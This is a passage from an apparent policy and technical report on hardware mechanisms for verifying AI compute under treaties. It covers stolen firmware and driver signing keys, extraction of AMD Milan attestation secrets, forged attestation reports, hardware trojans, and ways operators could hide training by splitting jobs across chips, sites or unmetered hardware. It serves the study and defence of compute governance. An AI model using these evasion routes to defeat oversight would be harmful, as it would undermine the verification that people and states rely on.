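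These accounts show that the thieves took two keys for signing Windows drivers, but not that they took a firmware-signing key, a GPU's attestation key or a key from NVIDIA's certificate authority. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* reports that the group also claimed to have firmware data and "everything about Falcon", a family of small control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs. Documents about these processors could help someone look for flaws, but they wouldn't let anyone sign firmware.

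The published files can't rule out a larger theft, because the group released only about 15% of the data it claimed to have, but its demands suggest that it didn't have a firmware-signing key. NVIDIA had limited how well some of its gaming GPUs could mine cryptocurrency, and the group threatened to release more data unless NVIDIA removed the limit. When that failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. This evidence is indirect, but a group that could sign GPU firmware probably wouldn't have needed NVIDIA to remove the limit.

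The theft had little direct effect on the example server. AI servers mostly run Linux, which doesn't use Windows' rules for drivers. The GPU's security processor checks firmware against NVIDIA's own keys, so a VeriSign certificate for Windows drivers can't be used to approve its firmware. The H100 was also not yet on sale.

The group's interest in the mining limit is more relevant to governance, because the limit was a manufacturer's restriction on how its customers could use their own chips, much as an operating license would be. A key that could unlock smuggled AI chips would attract much better-equipped thieves than Lapsus$. The group was loosely organized and included teenagers, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that it didn't use previously unknown software flaws.

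Withdrawing trust from the stolen certificates was also hard. Tom's Hardware warned that revoking them might stop some older, legitimate NVIDIA drivers from working. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to revoke them soon. In the meantime, administrators could block them with custom policies. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) reports that NVIDIA didn't respond to its questions about the certificates.

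Microsoft didn't end its general trust in such old certificates until four years later, when it announced that Windows would stop trusting drivers from its old "cross-signed" program by default, starting with the April 2026 update (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*). Under that program, outside certificate authorities issued certificates and driver publishers had to protect the private keys themselves, which Waxman says led to abuse and theft.

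Even after this change, Windows still accepts old drivers on a list of reputable ones that Microsoft maintains. Each Windows 11 computer also spends at least 100 hours and three restarts in an evaluation mode before the new policy takes effect. If it loads a driver that the policy would block, the evaluation starts again and the policy stays off. This avoids breaking computers that depend on old drivers, but leaves them exposed for longer.

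### MSI and PKfail

Two other leaks involved keys that PCs use to check their firmware. In 2023, attackers stole and published files from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. Binarly, which later found the Supermicro flaws, reported that the files contained firmware-signing keys for dozens of MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than 100.

Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors, checks the first firmware a computer runs. The computer's manufacturer chooses the key and permanently records a hash of it in the hardware. Anyone with the leaked keys could sign firmware that the affected models would accept, and a software update can't change the recorded hash. The keys belonged to MSI, so the leak didn't let anyone sign firmware as Intel, and it didn't affect every computer with Boot Guard.

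PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, involved the platform key at the top of a PC's Secure Boot system. Whoever has this key can change the list of software the computer is allowed to start. The firmware company AMI had supplied a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST", which manufacturers were supposed to replace before selling their computers. Hundreds of models went on sale with the test key still installed, and its private half later appeared in a public code repository.

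A firmware update can install a new platform key, so manufacturers could repair PKfail without replacing hardware, as long as owners installed the update. The same mistake in an AI server would be harder to repair if the operator wanted to start unapproved software.

### The root secret in AMD's Milan processors

An attacker can also extract a key from the hardware without breaking into the manufacturer. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had used software alone to recover the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from EPYC Milan processors. Milan, the third generation of EPYC server processors, was the first to support SEV-SNP, AMD's current technology for confidential virtual machines.

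AMD designed SEV-SNP to fix a problem with its earlier technology. Processors using that technology signed reports with one permanent key, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and sign a report that listed any firmware version.

In SEV-SNP, each firmware version has its own key. The processor starts from a root secret fused into the chip, *s*₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a hash function H:

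*s*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵥ)

In simplified form, firmware version *v* receives a secret, *s*ᵥ, from which the processor derives its attestation key. (Milan repeats the process for three layers of firmware.) Version 4 can compute version 3's secret by hashing its own once, but version 3 can't compute version 4's because nobody can practically reverse the hash. If version 3 has a flaw, a verifier can insist on version 4 and still trust the reports.

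In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan loads firmware. It released a fix and raised the version number. An attacker can still load the old firmware, because the flaw is in read-only code and Milan doesn't prevent this kind of rollback. But the old firmware receives only the old version's secret, so its reports would show that it was out of date. Shen and Qin agree that this protected effectively against the original flaw.

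The researchers then showed that software running under the old firmware could recover the root secret itself. The attacker needs full control of the host software and the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the board, which a BMC can provide. Earlier researchers had extracted such secrets from the same generation of processors, but only by physically attacking the hardware. The software attack needs no special equipment and is the kind of attack SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

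An attacker who has the root secret can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The attacker can then sign a report that falsely lists the processor's firmware as the latest version.

In January 2026, Shen and Qin told AMD about the first stage of the attack, which runs unauthorized code on the processor's security controller. In April, they reported the second stage, which extracts the root secret. AMD replied that one of its experts didn't believe any action was necessary, because the second stage depended on the first, which used a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. In a public notice in May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD called the first stage a "legacy attack" that it had mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. The notice doesn't discuss the root secret.

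AMD's statement about modern firmware, even if correct, doesn't help a remote verifier, which relies on the signed report to find out whether the firmware is modern. The operator could install the old firmware once, extract the root secret, and then reinstall the latest version. The update doesn't change the fused secret, so the operator could keep forging reports, even from another computer.

This also weakens AMD's advice about other flaws. After a separate flaw in how its processors check updates to their microcode (the low-level code that controls the CPU), AMD told customers that a confidential virtual machine could use the attestation report to verify that the fix was installed. If someone has extracted a Milan processor's root secret, a report with the right version number no longer proves that the fix is installed.

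Each processor has its own root secret, so the attacker has to repeat the extraction on each one. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and found that the next two generations have an extra check that blocks its first stage. But a list of known processors would not catch a forgery made with a listed processor's own key. The keys that AMD issues to cloud companies are probably exposed too, because they reach each processor through a channel that the processor's attestation key protects.

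If the example server used Milan processors, the inspecting party couldn't accept their reports as proof of what the operator was running. It would have to examine and seal the server before the operator could extract the secrets, or require different processors. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one", AMD, and cite the extraction as evidence that this trust can fail.

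For future processors, Shen and Qin recommend better hardware protection for the root secret. They also suggest deriving keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, as DICE does. AMD could then no longer issue several firmware releases under one version number or let newer firmware attest as an older version. Neither change would fix the Milan processors already in use.

### Making a theft harder or less damaging

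A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs files on request without releasing the key. An intruder who breaks into the company's network may still be able to request signatures, but only while they have access. If the key is stored as an ordinary file instead, the intruder can copy it in seconds and use it for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the groups it studied looked for carelessly stored credentials, such as administrator passwords in a spreadsheet and cloud access keys in Slack messages.

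Chips need similar protection for their own keys. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI chips lack dedicated security modules, and that NVIDIA's GPUs have a more general-purpose system processor instead. A processor that does more jobs usually runs more code, so it is more likely to have a flaw.

Manufacturers can limit the damage by using a separate key for each product, so that a thief who steals the key for H100 firmware can't also alter every other GPU the company sells. This separation can easily fail. In the PKfail case, many manufacturers ended up using the same key, which none of them had created. Separate keys also help less if a company stores them all in the same place.

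For licenses, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two out of three. A threshold signature achieves something similar with a single public key. Each regulator holds a share of the private key, and a minimum number of them must take part to produce a signature. Nobody needs to assemble the whole key, and the chip has only one signature to check.

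Suppose each of three regulators has a 5% chance of having its key or key share stolen over some period, independently of the others. The table compares the risk of forged licenses with the risk of a stoppage, assuming each regulator also has a 5% chance of being unavailable.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge licenses | Chance that nobody can issue licenses |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator, with no others | 5% | 5% |
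| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring signatures from two of three regulators reduces the risk of both forgery and one regulator blocking licenses. Requiring all three makes forgery very unlikely, but any one regulator could then stop every licensed chip. Rival states might want this veto, though it would also let one state shut down the others' data centers. If all three regulators use the same security module or software, a single flaw could expose more than one key.

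Threshold signing could protect firmware as well. If NVIDIA and an inspecting party both had to approve each release, a thief would need to compromise both. But the two parties could still approve firmware with a backdoor that neither had noticed.

A public log can help outsiders detect misuse of a stolen key. The manufacturer records a hash of every firmware release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite, and verifiers reject firmware that isn't listed. Web browsers already use logs like this for website certificates. A thief could still sign altered firmware, but verifiers would reject it unless the thief also added it to the log, where the manufacturer could notice a release it hadn't made. A log offers no protection on a chip that starts any correctly signed firmware and never has to report to a verifier.

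### Revoking a key that an operator wants to keep

Revocation means telling whoever checks a signature to stop accepting a particular key. The inspecting party's verifier can stop accepting a device's attestation key without the operator's help. It should get the list of revoked certificates directly from the vendor, because a list supplied by the operator could be out of date. It can then reject the device's reports, even if the device is offline and never receives notice of the revocation.

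However, somebody first has to discover the theft. Lapsus$ announced its theft because it wanted money and publicity, but a state that had stolen a firmware-signing key would keep quiet. The vendor also gets no warning when an operator extracts a device's key, as in TEE.fail. Tee and Happel note that someone with physical access might be able to extract keys from GPUs using ion beams or laser scanning microscopes.

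Revoking a firmware-signing key is harder because the chip has to change. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's documentation for one version of the H100, which lists key revocation among the functions of the controller that checks the GPU's firmware. So NVIDIA could probably retire a stolen key on those GPUs. But hardware can have room for only a few such changes. Shen and Qin's map of Milan's fuses includes three positions for revoking AMD's public keys.

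Revoking a key invalidates everything the manufacturer signed with it, including legitimate firmware. The owner has to install firmware signed with a new key before the old key is revoked, because a chip that rejects its only firmware won't start.

An honest owner will usually install an update that revokes the stolen key, but an operator that benefits from the key can keep the chip offline and never install it. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of future chip purchases, and having each chip attest that it has updated. But altered firmware that the operator has already installed might falsely report that the chip has revoked the key. The attestation is useful only if it comes from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter.

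An expiry date doesn't solve the problem either. A chip without a trustworthy clock can't check whether a certificate has expired, and the operator may control the time that the chip receives from outside. Windows had access to the date and still accepted NVIDIA's expired certificates.

Operating licenses could put more pressure on the operator, because an offline chip would stop when its licenses ran out. The regulator could refuse to issue another license until the chip had revoked the old firmware key. The chip could still run until the operator had used up any saved licenses, so ten unused one-week licenses would allow another ten weeks. Petrie proposes requiring proof that owners have used their old licenses before they receive new ones.

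Shorter licenses would reduce the delay, but the chip must permanently record each one so that nobody can use it twice. Petrie estimates that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per license, each license would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Alternatively, the chip could exchange messages with the regulator to get fresh permission every time it starts.

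If someone steals the license-signing key, licenses can no longer stop an operator's chips, because the operator can renew the licenses itself. Licenses also can't stop a chip whose firmware has been altered to ignore them.

A separate guarantee processor might be easier to repair than a GPU. Baker and colleagues suggest separating the hardware that runs AI from the hardware that verifies it, because they expect on-chip mechanisms to have flaws that could require replacing millions of AI chips. If someone stole the key used to sign the guarantee processor's firmware, inspectors could replace it and keep the expensive GPU. They would still have to visit the site, open the enclosure and reseal it.

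## Who vouches for the chips and for the verifier?

Even if nobody has stolen a key, no device has a flaw, and the example server sends a full set of valid reports, the inspecting party still relies on the parties that designed the chips, manufactured them, decided which firmware measurements are acceptable, and run the service that compares the reports with those values. Any one of them could make a false claim look true while every signature remained valid.

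### One company in several roles

For an NVIDIA GPU, most of these roles belong to NVIDIA.

| Role | Who fills it | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | NVIDIA | Add a hidden function or publish false specifications |
| Factory | TSMC | Change the circuit before making it |
| Certificate authority | NVIDIA | Certify a fake device as a GPU |
| Firmware signer | NVIDIA | Approve firmware that leaves jobs out of the log |
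| Publisher of reference values | NVIDIA | List that firmware as acceptable |
| Operator of the verifier | NVIDIA, or a customer that runs its own | Issue a false result |

NVIDIA calls its reference-value service a "single, authoritative source", and other companies' verifiers, including Intel's, also depend on it. Customers can run the open-source verifier Trustee themselves, but in the setup NVIDIA documents, it sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier. Some boards have a separate root-of-trust chip, for which NVIDIA (2026) supports only its own attestation certificates.

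NVIDIA runs its verifier in an attested enclave in the cloud, which should stop the cloud company from tampering with the results. This does little to reassure someone who distrusts NVIDIA, which also supplies the reference values the verifier uses.

Reference values are especially hard to check when the firmware is secret. If the code is open, an outsider can compile it and compute the expected hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that an outsider without access to the code receives only the hash and learns that some program with that hash is running. A matching report from the example server would show that its GPUs started with firmware NVIDIA had listed, but not that the firmware has no backdoor.

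### Whose side the designer is on

A US regulator might accept this arrangement because it can demand documents from Nvidia, question its engineers and penalize false statements. Even an informal assurance has some value, because US officials can follow it up. Nvidia's representatives told Representative Foster that chip tracking was feasible but, according to Newsroom America, never put it in writing. Congress can still call them to testify.

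China has no such power over NVIDIA. If it were inspecting an American data center under a treaty, it would be relying on a company that answers to the government under inspection. Baker and colleagues plan for a government that could direct chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to work together to deceive the inspecting party. Many of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually consider.

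In this case, the inspecting party would fear hidden changes that make the chips appear compliant. A GPU could report approved firmware while running different firmware, or the designer could keep copies of the GPUs' attestation keys and sign false reports. The designer could also understate the chip's speed. If the GPUs were 30% faster than their data sheet states, a declared job that seemed to use them fully would leave about 23% of their capacity for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones to detect this, although the comparison would be approximate.

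If the United States were inspecting a Chinese data center, the chip designer would be on the inspector's side, and the operator would have more reason to fear that its GPUs contain a hidden function that leaks its models or shuts the chips down. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that governments could use hardware mechanisms to increase surveillance, and that companies may worry about their trade secrets.

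An operator may have concerns even if the chips have no hidden function. NVIDIA's privacy notice says that its attestation services collect IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. The company deletes this information when it no longer needs it, but until then NVIDIA, a foreign company to operators outside the US, could see which GPUs they are using and from which networks. Those operators also have to consider NVIDIA's tracking software, which can support US government audits.

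NVIDIA can also revoke its approval of a driver or of a GPU's built-in firmware, in which case NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to another version. Today, a failed attestation mostly matters to a tenant deciding whether to send its data. If a treaty required GPUs to pass attestation to keep running, NVIDIA, or a government able to give it orders, could halt a rival's data center by revoking approval.

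States have some reason to suspect hidden weaknesses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both standards were public, so publication alone may not reassure a suspicious government.

### Open designs

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source projects that develop hardware roots of trust. Both an inspecting party and the operator can study an open design for flaws. Aarne and Petrie called both projects promising in April 2025, but said that such efforts typically have limited resources. That July, Baker and colleagues wrote that thoroughly vetted open designs for AI verification still had to be developed and put into leading AI chips.

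With an open design, the inspecting party doesn't have to take the designer's word for what is in the root of trust. But it still has to trust that the factory built that design and that the rest of the GPU uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy that is on the chip but doesn't control it. Most of the GPU would also remain secret, including the circuits that do the computing.

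Open firmware would further reduce the need to trust NVIDIA. If NVIDIA published its source code and anyone could compile it to exactly the same program, each government could calculate the reference hashes itself instead of getting them from NVIDIA. The governments would still have to find any backdoor in the code. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that policy work, including advice from national cybersecurity agencies, treats open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols as prerequisites for independent verification of confidential virtual machines.

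Imamura proposes a way to check secret code without revealing it. One program, running in a TEE, compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the compiled program's hash. A second program, also in a TEE, tests the source code and signs the results. The verifier checks that both signed statements refer to the same source code and that the compiled program is the one running on the machine.

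Imamura's small prototype runs a security analyzer on Python code inside Intel's SGX, the technology whose keys the WireTap attack extracted. The developer could also run many tests and show only the good results, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify which tests it requires.

This method removes the need to trust the developer's reference values only if outsiders can inspect the compiling and testing programs. Otherwise, as Imamura notes, they must trust whoever supplies the reference values for those two programs. The method also depends on the chip vendor being honest. If NVIDIA's firmware went through this process on Intel processors, a Chinese inspector would have to trust Intel instead of NVIDIA, which would be little improvement for Beijing.

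Baker and colleagues' suggestion for handling secret code has a similar weakness. The operator and inspecting party would jointly simulate a compliant boot process on hardware that keeps the code confidential, and record the measurements it produces. They would not have to rely on each other's measurements, but they would have to trust the hardware that ran the simulation.

### Several verifiers and several signatures

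Each government could run its own verifier and judge the same evidence, so that none has to trust a single verifier's operator. This is the easiest remedy to adopt, because IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows that anyone can download NVIDIA's reference values. But if every verifier uses the same values from NVIDIA, a bad value will mislead all of them, so their agreement will provide little assurance.

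Running a local verifier could also limit what NVIDIA learns, since the GPU's full evidence wouldn't have to go to the company. But requests for a certificate's status would probably still reveal something about which GPUs somebody was checking.

Requiring several parties to sign each firmware release would help against stolen keys and also stop NVIDIA from changing the firmware on its own. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar rule for enforcement, so that no government could disable another's chips without the approval of others. Signature schemes that can do this already exist, but NVIDIA's GPUs check firmware against NVIDIA's keys, so the company would have to change its chips or their firmware to require other signatures.

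The signers could still miss a backdoor, especially if they can't read the source code, and no software review can rule out a hardware function that bypasses the signature check. Requiring several signatures should therefore do more to ease the operator's fear of a shutdown than the inspecting party's fear of faked compliance. It also lets any required signer block an urgent repair.

### Cutting chips open

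To find out whether a factory built the published design, inspectors can take a sample of chips apart. They remove one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues break the full check into parts:

- The layout in the photographs has to match the layout the designer published.
- The published layout has to match the logical design, with no extra analog circuits.
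- The logical design has to be free of backdoors.

Companies already take chips apart to investigate failures and patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list automated matching of a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. Another option would be to repeat the designer's steps from logical design to layout, but modern chip-design software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on one design and may not produce exactly the same layout twice.

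Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so scanning one from top to bottom would be slow. Baker and colleagues suggest cutting many copies at once, each down to a different layer. At a retail price of $30,000 per GPU, 100 copies would cost $3 million, not including equipment and the extra samples needed to reduce noise. Inspectors could save money by scanning only the security module, but they might then miss a connection elsewhere on the chip that bypasses it.

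Scanning could also cover the read-only boot code, which no attestation report measures. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware might hide itself during attestation, so inspectors may need to read that code directly from the silicon.

Researchers in Germany tested how well photographs reveal hidden changes in chips. They compared photographs of four chips with the chips' plans and found 37 of 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three changes they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometer process. Current AI chips use much newer processes with smaller features.

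In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reexamined the photographs to see whether better images would solve the problem. Designers assemble chips from ready-made logic circuits called standard cells. In all four chips, the researchers found cells with different functions that were impossible or very hard to tell apart. The 28-nanometer chip had five pairs that their method couldn't distinguish, so the problem lay largely in the cells rather than in blurry images.

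The researchers then changed the layout of a small open-source processor. Swapping two or three cells gave every program the highest privileges, which could let software bypass secure boot. They tested this in simulation and didn't manufacture the chip. Microscopes that reveal differences in the silicon's chemical doping might distinguish some of these cells, but scanning a whole chip this way would be expensive.

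The practical fix is for the designer to leave the look-alike cells out of the chip, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to take little extra space and slow the chip only slightly. They assume an honest designer who wants to catch a dishonest factory. A designer working with the operator could use those cells on purpose, so the inspecting party would have to check the published layout and reject any design that contained them.

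Avoiding those cells wouldn't stop every hidden change. Dorschel and colleagues consider only swaps between existing cells and write that no defense is practical against an attacker with essentially unlimited control of the factory. *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems, Volume 2025* describes a contest using a newer, 7-nanometer process, in which four teams with 23 chip designers tried to leave no room for hidden circuits and three attackers looked for openings. It reports that even highly optimized layouts kept at least some exploitable weaknesses.

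Scanning also destroys the chips, so it provides only statistical evidence about those that go into service. If the factory changed the masks it uses to print every chip, any sample would contain the change, but inspectors would still have to recognize it. If the factory altered only one batch, inspectors might never pick a chip from it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest assigning finished chips to customers at random, so that an operator working with the factory couldn't arrange to receive the altered ones.

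They also propose having representatives of each bloc supervise the factory continuously. Its machines would need the representatives' authorization to make a different design. This would spread trust among rivals who have good reason to watch one another, but it would require an international body with access to some of the world's most closely guarded factories.

If the chip's design is published, scanning could remove much of the need to trust the factory, because each side could choose its own samples and use its own laboratory. For now, scanning can catch some changes but can't certify that a chip has none, because some cells look alike and the matching software is unfinished.

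### Hardware from both sides

Rivals could also avoid trusting the same designer. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, each designed and manufactured by a different rival bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor couldn't produce a false result unless the other processor produced the same result. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the device if they believed the blocs wouldn't collude.

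With this design, neither bloc has to trust a foreign processor's results. The operator still has reason to fear a shutdown, because either bloc could lock the device by making its processor give a different output. The design also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, to protect the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, but they leave the technical details of combining the processors to future work.

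Less ambitiously, the inspecting party could supply monitoring equipment that sits outside the GPU, such as a network tap. Baker and colleagues point out that it could buy this equipment from suppliers it trusts, and run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers to expose a backdoor in one of them. The inspecting party would then depend less on NVIDIA, but the operator would have a rival's equipment connected to its servers and would want to take that equipment apart too.

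## Why do limits on single chips not add up to a limit on a cluster?

Even a chip that both sides trust can report only on its own work. Suppose each GPU in the example server has a perfect meter that counts its operations, and nobody can alter the meter or steal its keys. If the GPUs are H100s, the eight meters together might record about 8 × 10²¹ operations over the month. The total would be the same whether the server trained a small model by itself or was one of 1,250 servers training a very large one.

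Laws about AI training apply to the whole run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the main thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The number of operations in a run is

*C* = Σ *n*ᵢₜ × *x*ᵢₜ

added up over every chip *i* and every hour *t*. Here *n* is the number of operations the chip did in that hour, and *x* is 1 if the chip was working on this run and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect meter supplies *n*. It can't supply *x*, which depends on whether the chip's results went into the same model as other chips' results. A cap on training is therefore a claim about which chips worked together and for how long, and no single chip's evidence shows that.

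### Ten thousand compliant chips

Suppose a rule caps each chip at 10²² operations over its lifetime. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job achieves around 40% of that, so a chip would take about 290 days to reach the cap. If an operator has 10,000 of these chips, together they can do

10,000 × 10²² = 10²⁶ operations

The model reaches SB 53's threshold without any chip exceeding its cap.

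Lowering the per-chip cap doesn't help much. To keep 100,000 chips below 10²⁶ operations in total, the cap would have to be under 10²¹, which a chip reaches in 29 days. For a million chips, it would have to be under 10²⁰, which a chip reaches in about three days. A cap that low would also stop chips that only answer customers' questions, since a meter counts those operations too.

### Where the sum goes wrong

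Adding up the chips' operation counts is easy if someone has a complete list of the chips, and no job they ran can have used more operations than the total. If an operator's chips report 5 × 10²⁴ operations altogether, none of their jobs can have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If they report 10²⁶, they may have run one enormous job or a thousand small ones, so the total doesn't show whether any job reached the threshold.

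Limits on single chips can also fail over time. If each chip gets a fresh allowance every month, a run can continue into the next month. A counter that never resets would fix this for a run that stays on the same chips. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue on other chips that haven't used their allowances, so the count has to follow the model as well as the chips. The count may also have to cover a long period. Developers now have little reason to train for more than about four and a half months, because a later run with better hardware and software would overtake theirs. Rahman estimates that a treaty that slowed progress would extend that period to about two years.

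A job can also be split between owners or sites. If an operator rents 5,000 chips from each of two cloud companies, each company's records may show only half of the job. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. To detect a split job, the companies would have to combine their chip-hour counts and check who ultimately owns each customer. Their records would still leave out chips in the operator's own buildings.

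If each copy of a model carries a running total of the operations used to produce it, merging copies can count some operations twice. For example, two chips might start with copies that each have a total of 10²⁵, add 10²¹ operations each, and merge their results. Adding the two totals gives slightly more than 2 × 10²⁵, but the true figure is barely above 10²⁵, because both totals include the same earlier work. After ten such merges, the count would be about a thousand times too high. To avoid this, each chip can report only the operations it has added since the last merge, along with its identity and the time, so that each entry is counted once.

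Real duplication is harder to handle. If a server crashes and repeats an hour of training, its chips have done that hour's operations twice, but only one run contributes to the model. The rule has to specify whether both runs count. If it excludes repeated work, operators have a reason to label other work as repetition. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the accounting problems that a verification scheme has to solve.

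Clusters that mix attesting and non-attesting chips are the most serious case. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 chips have meters. The meters record 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the run's actual total, and every signed report is correct. Better meters wouldn't help, because the missing operations ran on chips without meters.

Developers could still build clusters that mix chips with and without meters for years after manufacturers started putting meters in every new chip, because older chips take a long time to displace. Rahman points out that newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to new ones. Consumer GPUs would also lack the security module that CNAS proposes, because it is meant only for high-performance data-center chips.

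### Adding the missing relation

Several proposals try to establish which chips work together. Each requires the inspecting party to trust something beyond the meter.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, proposed the "fixed set". *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes it as a small set of chips that are tightly networked with each other but can't easily be networked with others. A set of 72 GPUs as fast as the H100 would need about 110 years to do 10²⁶ operations, so limiting the size of each set would limit training very effectively, as long as the sets couldn't work together. The inspecting party has to trust the hardware and firmware that control every chip's links, as well as whoever decides which chips belong to which set.

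The RAND paper also covers offline licensing, the kind of renewable license that Petrie's firmware design would use. Each license covers only one chip, but the regulator can add up the licenses it issues. If a license lasts an H100 about a week, 10,000 chips would need more than 400,000 licenses to reach 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would see that many requests, but couldn't tell from them whether the chips were working on one job. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licenses only if auditors have received evidence that the chips' recent use followed the rules, which makes the license a way to demand evidence about the whole cluster. The inspecting party then has to trust the regulator's records, the firmware that enforces the license, and the auditors' evidence.

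Chips could also check their neighbors before exchanging data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections between components could help verify how a cluster is set up and, where regulations authorize it, limit how many chips can connect. Two chips would check each other's certificates, agree on keys, and refuse to communicate if either check failed. An old GPU without a certificate couldn't join, which helps with clusters that mix old and new chips.

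A limit on each chip's neighbors doesn't limit the cluster's size. In a ring of 10,000 chips, each chip has only two neighbors, yet all of them can contribute to one model, so someone has to combine the chips' separate records into a map of the whole cluster. The checks also have to cover every route out of the chip, since a GPU that blocks direct links to uncertified GPUs might still pass data to them through the CPUs. The inspecting party therefore has to trust the link hardware in every chip, the manufacturer's certificates, and the software on the CPUs.

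A host could provide the map by signing a list of the chips in its cluster, much as a lead attester does for the parts of one server. If the same chip appeared on two lists at the same time, the inspecting party would know that at least one was wrong. Petrie and Aarne note that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working in 2025 on using trusted execution environments to produce credible records of how a model was trained. To rely on a signed list of chips, the inspecting party would also have to trust the host's CPU and software. But two hosts could each sign a correct list of 5,000 chips while all 10,000 chips worked on the same model, so the inspecting party also needs a record of what data passed between the clusters.

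### Comparing declared work with total chip-hours

With compute accounting, inspectors don't have to map every connection. They work out how much computing a site could have done and ask the operator to account for all of it. Baker and colleagues list this as one goal of verification, and finding hidden data centers and large, decentralized collections of chips as another.

Ten thousand GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator declares 4.2 million for training, 2.5 million for serving customers and 0.2 million for repairs. That leaves 300,000 GPU-hours, or about 4%, unexplained. On H100s, this is enough for roughly 4 × 10²³ operations, well below the EU's threshold. With 100,000 GPUs, the same 4% would reach the threshold in less than two and a half months. The inspecting party can therefore tolerate only a smaller percentage error at a larger site.

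The declared jobs may also take fewer hours than the operator claims. According to Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026), Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 38% to 43% of its chips' peak speed. If an operator reports 38% for a job that runs at 43%, the job finishes in 88% of the declared time, leaving 12% free for other work. Estimating how efficiently a declared job could have run is one of the open research problems Baker and colleagues list.

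An inspecting party that uses separate power readings has to trust the sensors, the list of chips, and its own estimate of how long each job should take. A mixed cluster in the declared building would show up in the power readings even if most of its chips had no meters. If the other chips were in a different building, accounting at the declared site would miss them.

The guarantee processors in the flexHEG designs could count operations more directly. Ansari says they could avoid double counting because they monitor everything that goes into and out of their chips. Petrie and Aarne require the processors to authenticate one another so they can coordinate guarantees about jobs that use many chips. In principle, a guarantee processor could attach a signed count to the data it sends and refuse to send model data to any chip that lacks one of these processors.

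This would supply both *n* and *x* in the formula, so it comes closest to measuring what the law limits. According to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), the parties to an agreement could also jointly update the rules, which would be useful if changes in training methods made the counting rule outdated. The inspecting party would have to trust every chip's guarantee processor and enclosure across the cluster. If one processor under-reported, the total would be wrong for every model its chip had worked on.

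### Training over slow and distant links

Limits on communication can replace limits on computing only if training needs fast links. In ordinary training, copies of a model on different servers exchange corrections after every step, over connections that carry tens of gigabytes per second. DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, lets each copy take many steps before combining its changes with the others'. Later versions also compress the changes heavily.

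Distance alone is no longer much of an obstacle to linking data centers. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with around 1,500 GPUs in each, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Rahman also cites a 2025 study that found it feasible to join 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

Training over ordinary internet connections has improved quickly, though the models are still small compared with the frontier:

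| Run | Parameters | Operations | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at a time, each with eight H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |
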